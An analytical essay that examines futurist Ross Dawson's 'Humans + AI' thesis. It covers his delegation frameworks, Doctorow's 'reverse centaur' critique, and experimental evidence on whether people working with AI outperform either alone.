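# Ross Dawson's "Humans + AI" thesis: AI as a complement to people rather than a replacement

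## Who Ross Dawson is and what he argues

Ross Dawson, an Australian futurist and author, argues that companies should use artificial intelligence to extend what people can do rather than set out to replace them. He calls this principle for designing work "Humans + AI". He applies it to single tasks, teams and whole organisations, and addresses it mainly to boards and executives. It rests on the claims that people and AI together do better than either does alone, and that AI used in this way can leave people with plenty of work. Both claims became much easier to test after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and brought text-writing AI into ordinary offices.

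In a 2024 FuturePod podcast interview, *Amplifying Cognition*, Dawson said he studied physics, sold computers, worked in stockbroking at Merrill Lynch, moved to Japan and became a financial journalist, and has worked full-time as a futurist since 2006. His five books run from *Developing Knowledge-Based Client Relationships* (2000), about professional firms, to *Thriving on Overload* (2022), about coping with too much information. He advises boards and, by his own count, has given keynotes and workshops in 35 countries. He has a commercial interest in the "Humans + AI" thesis because he sells keynotes, strategy sessions and courses on it, runs a members' community under that name, and is developing ThoughtWeaver, a software product for thinking with AI.

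### The terms

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did before. If a bookkeeper sorts a café's receipts every month and tells the owner where the money is going, software that sorts the receipts automates part of her job. Augmentation means using AI to make a person better at work they still do. The bookkeeper's work is augmented if she asks an AI model to look for odd patterns in the spending, checks what it finds and gives the owner better advice as a result.

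Those two words describe what happens to tasks, while "complement" and "substitute" describe what happens to the value of a worker. AI complements the bookkeeper if it makes her work more valuable, perhaps because the owner will pay more for the better advice. It substitutes for her if the owner buys the software and stops hiring her. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. Told to close the March accounts, it would fetch the bank statements, match the receipts, write to suppliers about missing invoices and file the result.

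The two pairs of words do not correspond. Automating the sorting may complement the bookkeeper by freeing hours for advice, while augmenting her may put colleagues out of work if she can now serve as many clients as three bookkeepers did before. Dawson tends to use "augment" and "complement" interchangeably, which is harmless when discussing one person's work but less so when discussing a whole workforce.

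### Older versions of the idea

The idea of a partnership between people and computers is more than sixty years old. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people should set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had recorded how he spent his own working time and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" hours went on preparatory tasks such as finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. He thought it quite possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then believed only they could do, and he guessed that the partnership might last ten years or five hundred before that happened.

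Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, drew up a broader programme in "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962). He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their language, tools and methods. On this view, a better machine achieves little unless training and working methods improve with it. His laboratory later built the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext. Dawson (2025), in *HAI Launch episode*, named Engelbart as a forerunner and said that amplifying human intelligence is "really what AI should be about".

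The best-known trial of such a partnership was in chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could each consult a computer. Players came to call such human-computer teams "centaurs", and for some years a person with an engine could beat the same engine playing alone. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an open online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with chess programs. Kasparov credited their win to a better process for working with the machines.

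Then the engines grew stronger. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled the program was far more likely to spoil a good move than to find a better one, and the human partner contributed little or nothing. In top correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw. Ross Dawson includes centaur chess in his glossary of Humans + AI terms, but the single-line entry does not mention this decline in the human's contribution. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and most office work has neither, so the chess example is not enough to predict what will happen in an accountancy firm or a hospital. It does show that a partnership can be the best arrangement for a time and then stop being the best, as Licklider had allowed.

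### From a line in a diagram to a "movement"

Dawson was arguing that AI should complement people before the current generation of systems appeared. *Value from Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a diagram with notes, meant for board discussions of strategy. Under governance, he listed "Design to complement humans" alongside items such as bias auditing and human oversight. In the notes on strategy, he predicted that collaboration between people and machines would create almost all value in the future, and concluded that companies should always use AI to help employees perform better in roles that would also change. He was never against automating tasks. The same diagram lists automation among the applications of AI, with robotics and vehicle operation under it, and Dawson expected customer communication to keep shifting towards machines.

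Dawson published *Thriving on Overload* in September 2022. ChatGPT was released within three months, and he has said that he came upon the phrase "Humans Plus AI" almost immediately, as a way to pull together two decades of work. He published the first diagrams under that name in February and March 2023, and reissued his 2018 framework with them. In a podcast episode that March, *Ross Dawson on Humans + AI, amplifying cognition, thinking tools*, Dawson (2023) told companies to "forget replacing people" and start by asking how to make the best use of the people they had. By July the theme was taking up most of his working time, Dawson (2023) explained in *Launch of Amplifying Cognition podcast*, and he renamed his podcast from *Thriving on Overload* to *Amplifying Cognition*. He renamed it *Humans + AI* in April 2025.

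Dawson (2025) went further in *Ross Dawson on Levels of Humans + AI in Organizations*, an October episode, telling listeners that "Humans Plus AI is a movement" and that they were part of it. The page advertising his keynote *Building Humans + AI Organizations* describes him as the movement's recognised leader. These descriptions come from Dawson and his publicity material, so they are poor evidence of how many people or companies follow the principle.

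### The argument in steps

Dawson makes his case in talks, interviews and diagrams, mostly in fragments. Put in order, the fragments form an argument of five steps.

1. People have abilities that AI lacks. Dawson, in *Macro workflow roles, how directors use GenAI, more augmentation*, an issue of his newsletter, described the abilities of people and AI as "distinctive and complementary". This is a factual claim.
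2. A company can deploy AI to replace its people or to complement them. This too is a factual claim, and hardly anyone disputes it.
3. The choice between the two is open: leaders make it, and the technology does not make it for them. This is a factual claim, and a contested one.
4. Complementing people produces better results and better work. That it produces better results is a factual claim. What makes work "better" for the person doing it is partly a value judgement.
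5. Leaders should therefore design for complementing. This is a value judgement, which draws on the earlier steps and also on a conviction that people come first.

Dawson explains the third and fourth steps most fully in *Thriving In The Human+AI Change*, a podcast interview with The Inner Game of Change about managing change in organisations. He described leaders' intentions as an "almost binary" choice between using AI to augment their people and getting rid of people wherever they can. But he accepts a mixture at the level of tasks, with AI taking over some tasks, some roles becoming redundant and new ones appearing.

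Dawson expects human-centred companies to win more because of their staff than because of their technology. He argued that employees can tell which intention their leaders hold, and that the most talented will join and stay with companies that want them to grow. Companies set on replacing people will keep some staff too, but those staff will not cooperate with the changes the companies need. Human-centred companies, he said, "will absolutely outperform". This mechanism is plausible and testable, but Dawson offered no figures for it in the interview. It also requires the gains in talent and goodwill to exceed what rivals save in wages. If they don't, companies that use AI to complement their staff will lose out to those rivals, and companies will have much less freedom in the choice in step three than he supposes.

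The fifth step can still hold if the fourth fails, though in a different form. In an interview with Imaginize.World, a podcast about shaping the future, Dawson called humans "the most extraordinary thing in the universe", and elsewhere he speaks of a "duty" to find the uses of AI that put humans first. Someone with those values might favour complementary design even if it reduced output. The fifth step would then be an ethical appeal that a board would have to weigh against the lost output, whereas Dawson tells boards that the ethical course is also the profitable one.

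### "Always in some way transcend machines"

In its modest version, the first step is that people can currently do useful things that AI does badly. Ross Dawson's *Humans + AI* (2023), a diagram subtitled "Mapping Intelligence", states a bolder version: "Humans will always in some way transcend machines with their distinctive intelligence."

He asserts this without arguing for it. The sentence appears alongside some twenty definitions of intelligence that he collected from psychologists, computer scientists and others, but those definitions do not support it. Several apply to machines as readily as to people. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which does not imply that either people or machines will stay ahead permanently. The sentence is also hard to reconcile with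 Dawson's view of forecasting, since he told The Inner Game of Change that predictions are almost always wrong.

His account of what is distinctively human has already changed once. In *Thriving on Overload*, he described synthesis, or drawing ideas together into an understanding, as a uniquely human capability. Six months after the book came out, Dawson conceded on his podcast that generative AI arguably had some capacity for it. He then placed the human advantage at a higher level, in grasping what a connection means for a person, an organisation or a society, and said that AI was "a million miles away" from that. On this account, AI pushes people towards higher-order work. The concession was candid, but it shows that no achievement by a machine could refute the premise, because "in some way" names no specific ability.

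Even if the premise is true, it supports the argument less than it seems to. Human chess players are still distinctive in many ways, but chess engines no longer benefit from their help. The fourth step holds only if what is distinctive about people improves the result, or is something that customers will pay for or colleagues value. Whether it does depends on the kind of work and the time. Dawson's practical advice needs only the modest version of the premise, which has to be checked again whenever the systems improve.

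### The seven workflow principles

The most compact version of that advice is Ross Dawson's March 2023 *Humans + AI* diagram of workflow principles, which consists of seven words with a sentence for each.

The first, "value", is the belief that everyone has unique and valuable abilities. The second, "augment", is the belief that the best use of AI is to amplify what people can do. "Skills" follows from these beliefs, since people have to learn to use AI well. Engelbart had similarly insisted that tools achieve little without training.

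The other four describe a procedure. "Outcomes" means starting from what one wants to achieve. For the bookkeeper, that might be a café owner who understands her costs, with the tidy ledger only a means to it. "Allocate" means listing the roles in the work and deciding which ones people do best and which AI does best, so the software does the sorting and the bookkeeper talks with the owner. "Integrate" means joining those roles into a smooth sequence, so that the bookkeeper gets the software's doubtful cases before she meets the owner. "Iterate" means experimenting, assessing and revising as the technology changes.

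Dawson's commitments are in tension with his procedure. Allocating work to whoever does it best favors neither people nor machines, and iteration requires a company to repeat the exercise with every better system. If AI came to do the bookkeeper's roles better one after another, a company following "allocate" would hand each one over, while "augment" would still require it to amplify her. The seven principles contain no rule for that case. Dawson's implicit answer is that people will always keep some advantage. Much of his argument depends on this premise, but he has not defended it.

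### Risk and regulation

Dawson is an optimist by temperament and, as he puts it, by profession, but he acknowledges the dangers of AI. When FuturePod asked him about regulation in September 2024, he placed himself "vaguely in the middle". He said that AI absolutely needs regulation and governance, and listed risks from bias in models and effects on jobs to "rogue AI". He thought stopping AI development would be neither useful nor possible, and gave ClimateGPT, an AI system for work on climate change, as an example of what would be lost. His answer was short and named no particular law. In April 2025 he mentioned a "conceivably existential risk", praised the people who work on such problems, and described his own mission as presenting a positive vision of what people and AI could do together.

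He discusses the dangers of everyday use at more length. He told The Inner Game of Change that people were already falling in love with AI systems, that companies design some of these systems to maximise engagement, and that an agent with enough information about its user to be helpful also has enough to manipulate them. He told Imaginize.World that society could split between those who augment their thinking with technology and those who cannot afford to or choose not to.

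The danger closest to his thesis is overreliance, which means accepting AI output without the checking or thinking that the task needs. He called it the greatest risk with AI in an April 2025 conversation with the entrepreneur Kunal Gupta, transcribed on My Podcast Data's *Humans + AI* page. The risk is awkward for him because it arises when people work with AI, as he recommends. For example, a bookkeeper who approves whatever the software suggests has not been replaced, and her company may still count her as augmented.

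Dawson distrusts a popular safeguard, the "human in the loop", which usually means that a person gives final approval to an AI system's decision. In the newsletter issue *AI for better understanding, building a Humans + AI brain*, he said this is usually the wrong structure because over time it erodes the judgement that the approval depends on. He prefers to vary the human role with the decision. In July 2023, he said that companies can fully automate low-level decisions if they keep enough oversight to catch bias and other errors, but that "humans must make" strategic decisions, with AI as a tool.

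## Dawson's frameworks for dividing work, and the case examples behind them

Under Dawson's seven workflow principles, a company decides which roles suit people and which suit AI, but the principles do not list the roles. He had listed them a few weeks earlier in a February 2023 diagram called "Macro Workflow Roles", which has "Humans + AI" at its centre and fourteen roles around it, seven for AI and seven for people.

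| Roles for AI | Roles for people |
|---|---|
| Generation: writing, images, video, code, outlines, reasoning | Framing: objectives, context, limits, standards, compliance |
| Ideation: ideas, options, scenarios, starting points | Assessment: judgement, quality control, validation, bias, ethics |
| Challenges: critiques, counter-arguments, hidden assumptions | Curation: choosing options, filtering responses, setting priorities |
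| Analysis: categorising, evaluating, debugging, forecasting | Synthesis: sense-making, understanding, perspective, wisdom |
| Information: finding and presenting facts | Networks: expert views, discussion, collective intelligence |
| Adaptation: summaries, translation, tailored explanations | Engagement: empathy, relationships, influence |
| Refinement: improvements, alternatives, clarification | Feedback: inputs to AI models, fine-tuning, usage patterns |

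The columns are separate lists, and the entries in a row do not form pairs.

Suppose a café owner asks her bookkeeper whether to open on Mondays. The bookkeeper gives an AI model the owner's budget and her goals for the business. The model analyses the takings, proposes options and lists objections to the most attractive one. The bookkeeper then checks the figures, picks the most useful options and discusses them with the owner. People do the first and last parts of the work, and AI does most of the middle.

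In a note on the diagram, Dawson added that humans can also perform many of the AI roles, but he did not mention the reverse. That omission matters more now than it did in early 2023. The division was never clear, since he assigned "evaluation" to AI and "judgment" to people without saying how they differ. The human role of feedback is also partly to improve AI models, which may then become good enough to take over some curation and assessment.

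### Handing over decisions

Dawson treated decisions in more detail in a diagram called "Decision Structures". He started with four types of decision: strategic, tactical, routine and micro. He then listed the factors that affect how a company should use AI in a decision, mainly complexity, impact and frequency. A note adds the clarity of the decision, the available data, volatility and time pressure.

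The core of the diagram is a ladder of five delegation levels:

1. **Human only.** AI plays no part.
2. **AI contextual input to humans.** AI supplies background, and people decide.
3. **AI recommendation to humans.** AI proposes an answer, and people accept or reject it.
4. **Humans for exceptions.** AI decides ordinary cases and passes on unusual ones.
5. **Fully delegated to AI.** AI decides every case.

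Dawson also sketched four decision sequences, which he calls archetypes. AI may decide alone, make a recommendation for a human to approve, or provide analysis, after which a human judges and decides. In the longest sequence, AI supplies input, a human assesses it, AI analyses the options and a human decides. A separate panel divides the work within a decision into six stages.

| Stage | People | AI |
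|---|---|---|
| Decision awareness | Understand the issues strategically | Identify trends and emerging issues |
| Define decision | Set scope and objectives | Analyse context, identify parameters |
| Generate options | Contribute ideas and diverse outlooks | Generate options, predict results |
| Assess options | Apply judgement and decision frameworks | Analyse data, recommend |
| Decision | Apply experience and AI inputs | Decide automatically, where delegated |
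| Post decision | Monitor and review | Analyse outcomes, improve the model |

The last panel covers governance. Dawson asks who is responsible for the decision, whether the company can explain automated decisions, what data and models those decisions are based on, and how the company can find and address bias.

A bank might receive thousands of applications a month for personal loans of about £2,000. Each application is simple, the bank loses little if it gets one wrong, and it has years of repayment records to learn from. These factors favour "humans for exceptions", in which AI approves or refuses the ordinary applications and a loan officer handles the unusual ones, such as one from an applicant whose income has just doubled.

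A £20 million loan to a property developer is complex, rare and large enough to hurt the bank's annual results, so the bank might choose "AI contextual input" and the longest of the four sequences. AI detects rising office vacancies in the developer's city, and executives consider what that means for the bank's lending as a whole. They set the objective and the most they are willing to lose, while AI identifies the relevant measures, such as rent compared with interest payments. Lending staff and AI both propose terms, and AI predicts the chance of default under each. The credit committee decides after weighing this analysis against the bank's policy and its own knowledge of the developer. Afterwards, staff monitor the loan and AI compares its forecasts with what happened.

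Dawson provides no scores or thresholds for turning the factors into a level, so the bank must supply its own rule. He also does not specify whether impact means the effect on the bank or on the applicant. Refusing a £2,000 loan is trivial for the bank but may be serious for the applicant. High frequency makes automation worthwhile, but it also multiplies errors. If the bank handles 50,000 applications a year and AI wrongly refuses 2 per cent, that is 1,000 people, perhaps mostly from one part of town. The governance questions about bias and explanation therefore matter at least as much for the small loans as for the large one.

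Engineers devised similar scales long before Dawson. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, from a human doing everything to a computer acting without regard to the human. Their scale includes details that Dawson's five levels leave out, such as whether a person has time to veto an action and whether the computer reports what it has done.

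Dawson has since divided his ladder into twelve levels. *Framework*, his page on delegation in decision-making, gives an example of each. Personal healthcare choices and the allocation of humanitarian aid are "human only", and AI management of traffic flow is at the opposite end. AI red-teaming, in which people make the decision and AI looks for weaknesses in it, is one step from "human only". Much further along, AI manages the money that customers owe a company and passes overdue or disputed payments to people. The healthcare example suggests a reason for human control other than skill, because a patient may be entitled to choose even if an AI system would choose better. Dawson does not list this kind of entitlement among his factors.

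They also omit reversibility. In June 2026, MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) published a simpler scheme, drawing on interviews with executives. It sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, which includes how hard a wrong decision is to reverse. This addition is useful for the bank, which can reconsider a refusal if the applicant appeals but may never recover money it has paid out.

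### Patterns for AI agents

With AI agents, the choice of who does what covers the workflow around each decision as well as the decision itself. In *Framework*, a February post on agents and organisation design, Dawson (2025) named three ways agents create value. Automation replaces people with "digital workers" for specific functions. Productivity comes from dividing tasks between people and agents according to their "comparative advantages". Augmentation gives people cognitive support that expands what they can do.

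The word "comparative" marks a change from the 2023 principle of giving each role to whoever does it best. Even if AI were better than the bookkeeper at everything, it could make sense for her to do the tasks where its advantage is smallest, if AI capacity is scarce. Dawson does not develop this point, though it would help answer what his principles recommend once AI is better at every task.

He then described two basic workflows. In the "Human-AI Sandwich", a person supplies the intent and context, AI carries out the task, and a person reviews and refines the result. In "AI with Humans-in-the-Loop", AI performs the main task or makes the main decision, people approve it or give feedback at critical points, and AI then acts on their response or improves its work.

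For more advanced workflows, Dawson proposed orchestration, in which people and agents work towards an outcome while "orchestration agents", supervised by humans, keep adjusting the steps as conditions change. In an accountancy firm near a tax deadline, such an agent might pass routine filings to other agents and send more of the difficult client calls to the bookkeeper. Dawson does not explain how people would supervise a workflow that keeps changing, which is probably the hardest part of the design.

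Dawson accepts that AI agents will replace people in particular functions, and he observes that many companies begin with such replacements. But he rejects replacement as the organising aim, writing that successful redesign "will not be about replacing humans with AI". This distinction gives an individual worker little protection, because a company can automate one function after another, each for a good reason, without adopting replacement as its aim.

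### The reverse centaur

Cory Doctorow, a Canadian science-fiction writer and technology activist, uses the term "reverse centaur" for what can go wrong when people work in the loop. He calls a person with a machine as an assistant a centaur. A reverse centaur is a person "conscripted" to serve as the machine's helper, according to his 2026 book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas.

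One of Doctorow's examples is radiology. He imagines a salesman telling the head of a hospital group to fire nine out of ten radiologists, save $20 million a year, and pay half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists must check the AI's diagnoses at a superhuman pace and stay alert even though it is usually right. If it misses a tumour, they take the blame because they signed the diagnosis.

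Doctorow has also described a centaur version, in which the hospital keeps all its radiologists and they get a second opinion from AI on each X-ray they assess. If the two disagree, the radiologist looks again. Diagnosis improves, but the radiologists get through fewer X-rays and the hospital also has to pay for the software. His objection is therefore about money, since this better arrangement raises costs for a business that buys AI to reduce them.

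Dawson's frameworks contain a good reply. On his ladder, using AI for a second opinion is close to AI red-teaming, while in the salesman's version AI recommends and a human approves. A board that took impact seriously would choose the second opinion, because a missed tumour can do serious harm. Dawson also shares some of Doctorow's worry. He calls final approval by a human usually the wrong structure, and *Magnificent humanity, benchmarks for human augmentation, accelerating science, and more* promotes deliberately keeping some friction in AI-assisted thinking. For a radiologist, that could mean recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

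But the reply depends on a board that is willing to pay. The humans-in-the-loop pattern does not specify how many radiologists there are, how long each has for a scan or whether they have the authority to refuse a faster pace, and these details separate a centaur from a reverse centaur. It also does not specify what the people in the loop do. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) described three very different ways of filling that role. Their "self-automators" accept AI output almost unchanged, but would look the same on an organisation chart as their more careful colleagues.

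Doctorow does not oppose AI. Soltys (2026), in *Cory Doctorow on using AI without letting AI use you*, reported that Doctorow uses it regularly and rejects the idea that people have no say in how change happens. Dawson also insists that nothing is inevitable, but they differ over whom to rely on. Dawson appeals to the executives who buy the systems, whereas Doctorow asks whom a technology serves and whom it acts upon, and expects cost-cutting executives to give the wrong answer.

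### Six levels of organisation

Dawson's broadest framework covers the whole company and its partners. Dawson, in *6 levels of Humans + AI in organizations, trust patterns*, introduced it in 2025 while preparing a keynote for LinkedIn. In an October podcast episode, Dawson went through the levels from the bottom up and gave an example of each:

1. **Augmented individuals** use AI for their own reasoning, creativity and work. His example is Morgan Stanley's wealth management business.
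2. **Human-AI hybrid teams** include people and AI agents who learn together and understand each other's roles. Schneider Electric uses AI alongside staff on the factory floor and in office work.
3. **Learning communities** use AI to tailor training and to match colleagues who face similar problems. Siemens has built a range of learning pathways.
4. **Fluid talent** means moving people to wherever their skills have the most value, with AI doing the matching. Unilever's FLEX programme offers assignments of around six weeks elsewhere in the company.
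5. **The evolutionary enterprise** keeps changing its structure in response to what people and AI detect. Maersk has grown from a shipping company into a logistics platform built on data.
6. **Ecosystem value co-creation** extends the collaboration to suppliers, customers and peers. MELLODDY was a joint project of drug companies.

Morgan Stanley's own announcements broadly support its place in the list. They describe an assistant, launched in 2023, that answers financial advisers' questions from the firm's research and internal documents. They also describe Debrief, a 2024 tool that takes notes in client meetings, if the client consents, and drafts a follow-up email for the adviser to edit. Both tools leave the client relationship to the adviser. Ross Dawson recommends this in a separate diagram on financial advice, in which people earn trust and help clients change their behaviour while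 AI handles routine tasks and risk analysis. In his podcast account, Dawson also says the bank's language models analyse client portfolios, which goes beyond what these two tools do.

MELLODDY fits less well. By the project's own account, ten drug companies took part between 2019 and 2022, and each kept its data on its own systems. Dawson speaks of pooling, but the companies trained a shared model by exchanging model updates, so they never pooled their data in the ordinary sense. The project is a good example of rivals cooperating through machine learning, but it shows little about how people and AI should divide work, and it ended before ChatGPT appeared.

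These are a practitioner's designs, with illustrations he chose to fit them. Dawson says the framework comes from extensive work with organisations, and that experience may well make it useful as a list of things for a board to discuss. But he did not compare his six examples with similar organisations that arranged their work differently, and he gave no figures for their results. The examples show at most that such arrangements exist, not whether a company gains by moving up the levels. A company that tried and failed would be as informative on that question as Maersk.

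### What the arrangement does to the person

The AI Capabilities Spiral addresses the concern that a workflow can produce good results while the person in it learns nothing. Dawson introduced a first version in 2025 in *Humans + AI Capability Spiral, AI for mental health, metacognitive agents*, in response to the debate about whether language models harm thinking. He returned to it in July 2026 in *Frontier models, AI Capabilities Spiral, cognitive prostheses, aligning agent work, and more*, where he arranged eight ways of using AI from the least to the most developmental.

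Task outsourcing and smart retrieval are at the base of the spiral and deliver results with little learning. Guided drafting, reflective prompting and dialectic exchange come next and keep the person actively thinking. The top levels are collaborative synthesis, metacognitive orchestration and the "co-evolution flywheel", which Dawson expects to build human capability over time. A bookkeeper who asks for a finished report is outsourcing. In a dialectic exchange, she might defend her view of the café's finances while the AI model argues against it. In metacognitive orchestration, she would also examine her own thinking and how she uses AI, and adjust.

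The order reflects how much a person develops, which may differ from how good the result is. Someone who has written the same kind of report a hundred times could sensibly outsource it, and Dawson said in 2025 that the sequence was "not really linear" because each level suits a particular context. He offers no measurements to show that the upper modes build capability, but experiments on overreliance and skill loss can test that hypothesis.

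Dawson's later frameworks move away from dividing up tasks. In late 2025, in *Humans + AI teaming, Diyi Yang on levels of human agency*, he complained that much thinking about the future of work was "highly reductionist" and offered a two-by-two grid instead. One axis runs from work as a bundle of tasks to work as solving problems and seizing opportunities as they emerge. The other runs from using a single tool to systems of many people and agents. Yet the fluid talent level, which he had explained that October, relies on breaking jobs into tasks. The two views can coexist if a company uses tasks to plan near-term work and problems to decide what the work is for, but Dawson has not explained how they fit together.

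In 2026 Dawson added a framework called "3 Elements Driving Human-AI Coevolution", which he recommends for checking whether a product encourages users to think more deeply or erodes their judgement. By August, he had moved on in his newsletter to "recursive self-improvement in Humans + AI systems".

### Which tasks workers want to hand over

Dawson's factors for delegating a decision do not include what workers want. In WorkBank, a Stanford University survey, more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they would like AI to take them over. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, used the answers to build a test for AI agents. They chose 35 occupations with an average score above 3, ranking them by total wages, and wrote 130 tasks based on duties that workers wanted to delegate.

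Reporters, for example, most wanted to hand over the job of checking reference material for facts. In the matching task, an agent gets several years of water-quality data, federal guidance and health surveillance records. It has to verify where pollution exceeded the thresholds, identify the communities at high risk and assemble material for publication. Tasks have about 36 pass-or-fail criteria on average, grouped into chains, and an agent earns credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. Li and colleagues tried 36 combinations of AI model and agent software on the 65 harder tasks. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored 45.9 per cent in May 2026, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 42.7 per cent. No model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19 per cent.

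Dawson welcomed the benchmark and told his readers that agents struggle most where people most want relief. The study cannot establish this, because it tests only duties that workers want to delegate. Agents score above 70 per cent on GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable tasks, but Li and colleagues also made their own tasks harder by including conflicting files and giving no partial credit. The scores soon became outdated as well. When Dawson summarised the study in July, he was already spending much of his time with Fable 5, a newer model.

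He also described the tasks that workers want to delegate as repetitive and requiring little judgement. The reporters' task hardly fits that description. It combines fact sourcing, which Dawson gave to AI in his 2023 diagram, with validation, which he gave to people. Li and colleagues also used an AI model to grade the agents' work, another job he gave to people. When they checked its scores against those of a stronger AI grader, the two differed by less than one percentage point.

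Dawson advises organisations to allocate tasks according to workers' preferences rather than assumptions about productivity. This would help a company avoid creating reverse centaurs, since few people would volunteer to check a machine's output all day. Preferences are a weaker guide to safety, because a reporter may be glad to give up fact-checking and still be the person most likely to catch a serious mistake. They also do not determine what happens to jobs. Li and colleagues present their benchmark as a step towards enhancing workers, but it measures how well agents finish tasks on their own. A newspaper could use a high-scoring agent to give its reporters more time for interviews, or to employ fewer reporters.

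## Do people and AI together outperform either alone? The experiments

In *Future Job Prosperity*, Dawson (2024) wrote that "in almost all domains" people and AI working together will get better results than either would alone. This is the first of 13 reasons he gives for optimism about jobs, and he offers no experiments or figures to support it.

Researchers compare a person working with AI against the person alone and against whichever of the two does better alone. They make both comparisons because a bookkeeper who sorts payments more accurately with AI than without it may still make more mistakes than the AI would alone. Beating the better of the two is called synergy, and Dawson claims synergy when he says "either". Beating the person alone is a lower bar, but it is the relevant one where law or ethics requires a person to decide.

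### Knowing when to defer

Suppose the bookkeeper has to decide whether each payment in a café's accounts is a business expense. She is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. Their errors are independent, meaning that she is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is. Multiplying the probabilities gives the first column of figures below. The second shows the results if the AI improves to 95 per cent.

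| Who is right | AI at 80% | AI at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 56% | 66.5% |
| Only the AI | 24% | 28.5% |
| Only the bookkeeper | 14% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 6% | 1.5% |

If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, the pair is right 75 per cent of the time (56 plus half of 38), which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI. If she always picks the right answer when one of them has it, the pair reaches 94 per cent. To beat the AI's 80 per cent, she must know when to defer well enough to choose correctly in more than 24 of their 38 disagreements, or about 63 per cent.

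With the better AI, the highest possible accuracy is 98.5 per cent, so she can add at most 3.5 points. She has to choose correctly in more than 89 per cent of disagreements to avoid doing worse than the AI alone.

The example is optimistic in assuming that the bookkeeper's errors are independent of the AI's. If she also gets wrong every payment that the AI gets wrong, the pair can't score higher than the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses how researchers might work with AI, similarly warns that an AI system may contribute little independent information. But the example is too pessimistic in another way, because it only lets the pair choose between two finished answers. When writing a report, the bookkeeper could combine the AI's analysis with what she knows about the owner and produce something neither would have written alone.

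### The 2024 baseline

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores usually vary by about 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

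People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). On the measures used in these experiments, an organisation would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

The difference between decision tasks and creation tasks was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, combining people and AI led to a loss (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the estimate was a gain of 0.19, but it was based on only 34 comparisons and was not significantly different from zero.

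Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When the same experimental design was used for spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, improvements in AI will keep moving tasks from the group where the combination does best to the group where the AI does better alone, as happened in chess.

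These experiments may not represent ordinary work. About 85 per cent of the comparisons came from decision tasks, and the analysis left out any task that a person and an AI system can do together but that one of them cannot attempt alone. Dawson could fairly object that collaboration is most useful for such tasks.

### Does generative AI change the result?

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis could classify or predict but not write or converse. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative systems. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, and overlapped very little with the 2024 set.

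The 2026 analysis also found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This shortfall is larger than the one in the earlier analysis, but it is weak evidence that the performance of people with AI has worsened relative to the better of the two. The margins of error of the two analyses overlap, and the 2026 shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

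The synergy result is based on much less evidence than the number of papers suggests, because only 54 of some 450 experiments tested the AI alone, giving 171 comparisons. The rest cannot show whether people working with AI did better than the AI alone, however large the benefit they reported. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed work, so the newest models are probably underrepresented. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people alone, so the estimate of 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

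Even with a negative average, people and AI together could outperform either alone in many particular jobs. But that average is hard to reconcile with synergy in "almost all domains", and Dawson now needs to support that claim with evidence.

### Doctors and diagnosis

Medicine has some of the clearest tests, since researchers can give doctors and an AI system the same cases and score the diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half the physicians could use a language model as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

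Later results are better for the doctors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians with and without live AI suggestions. Physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations with AI (75 per cent) and in 78 of 120 without it (65 per cent). This is good evidence that AI can help a doctor, but showing that the two together outperform either alone also requires knowing how the AI would have done by itself.

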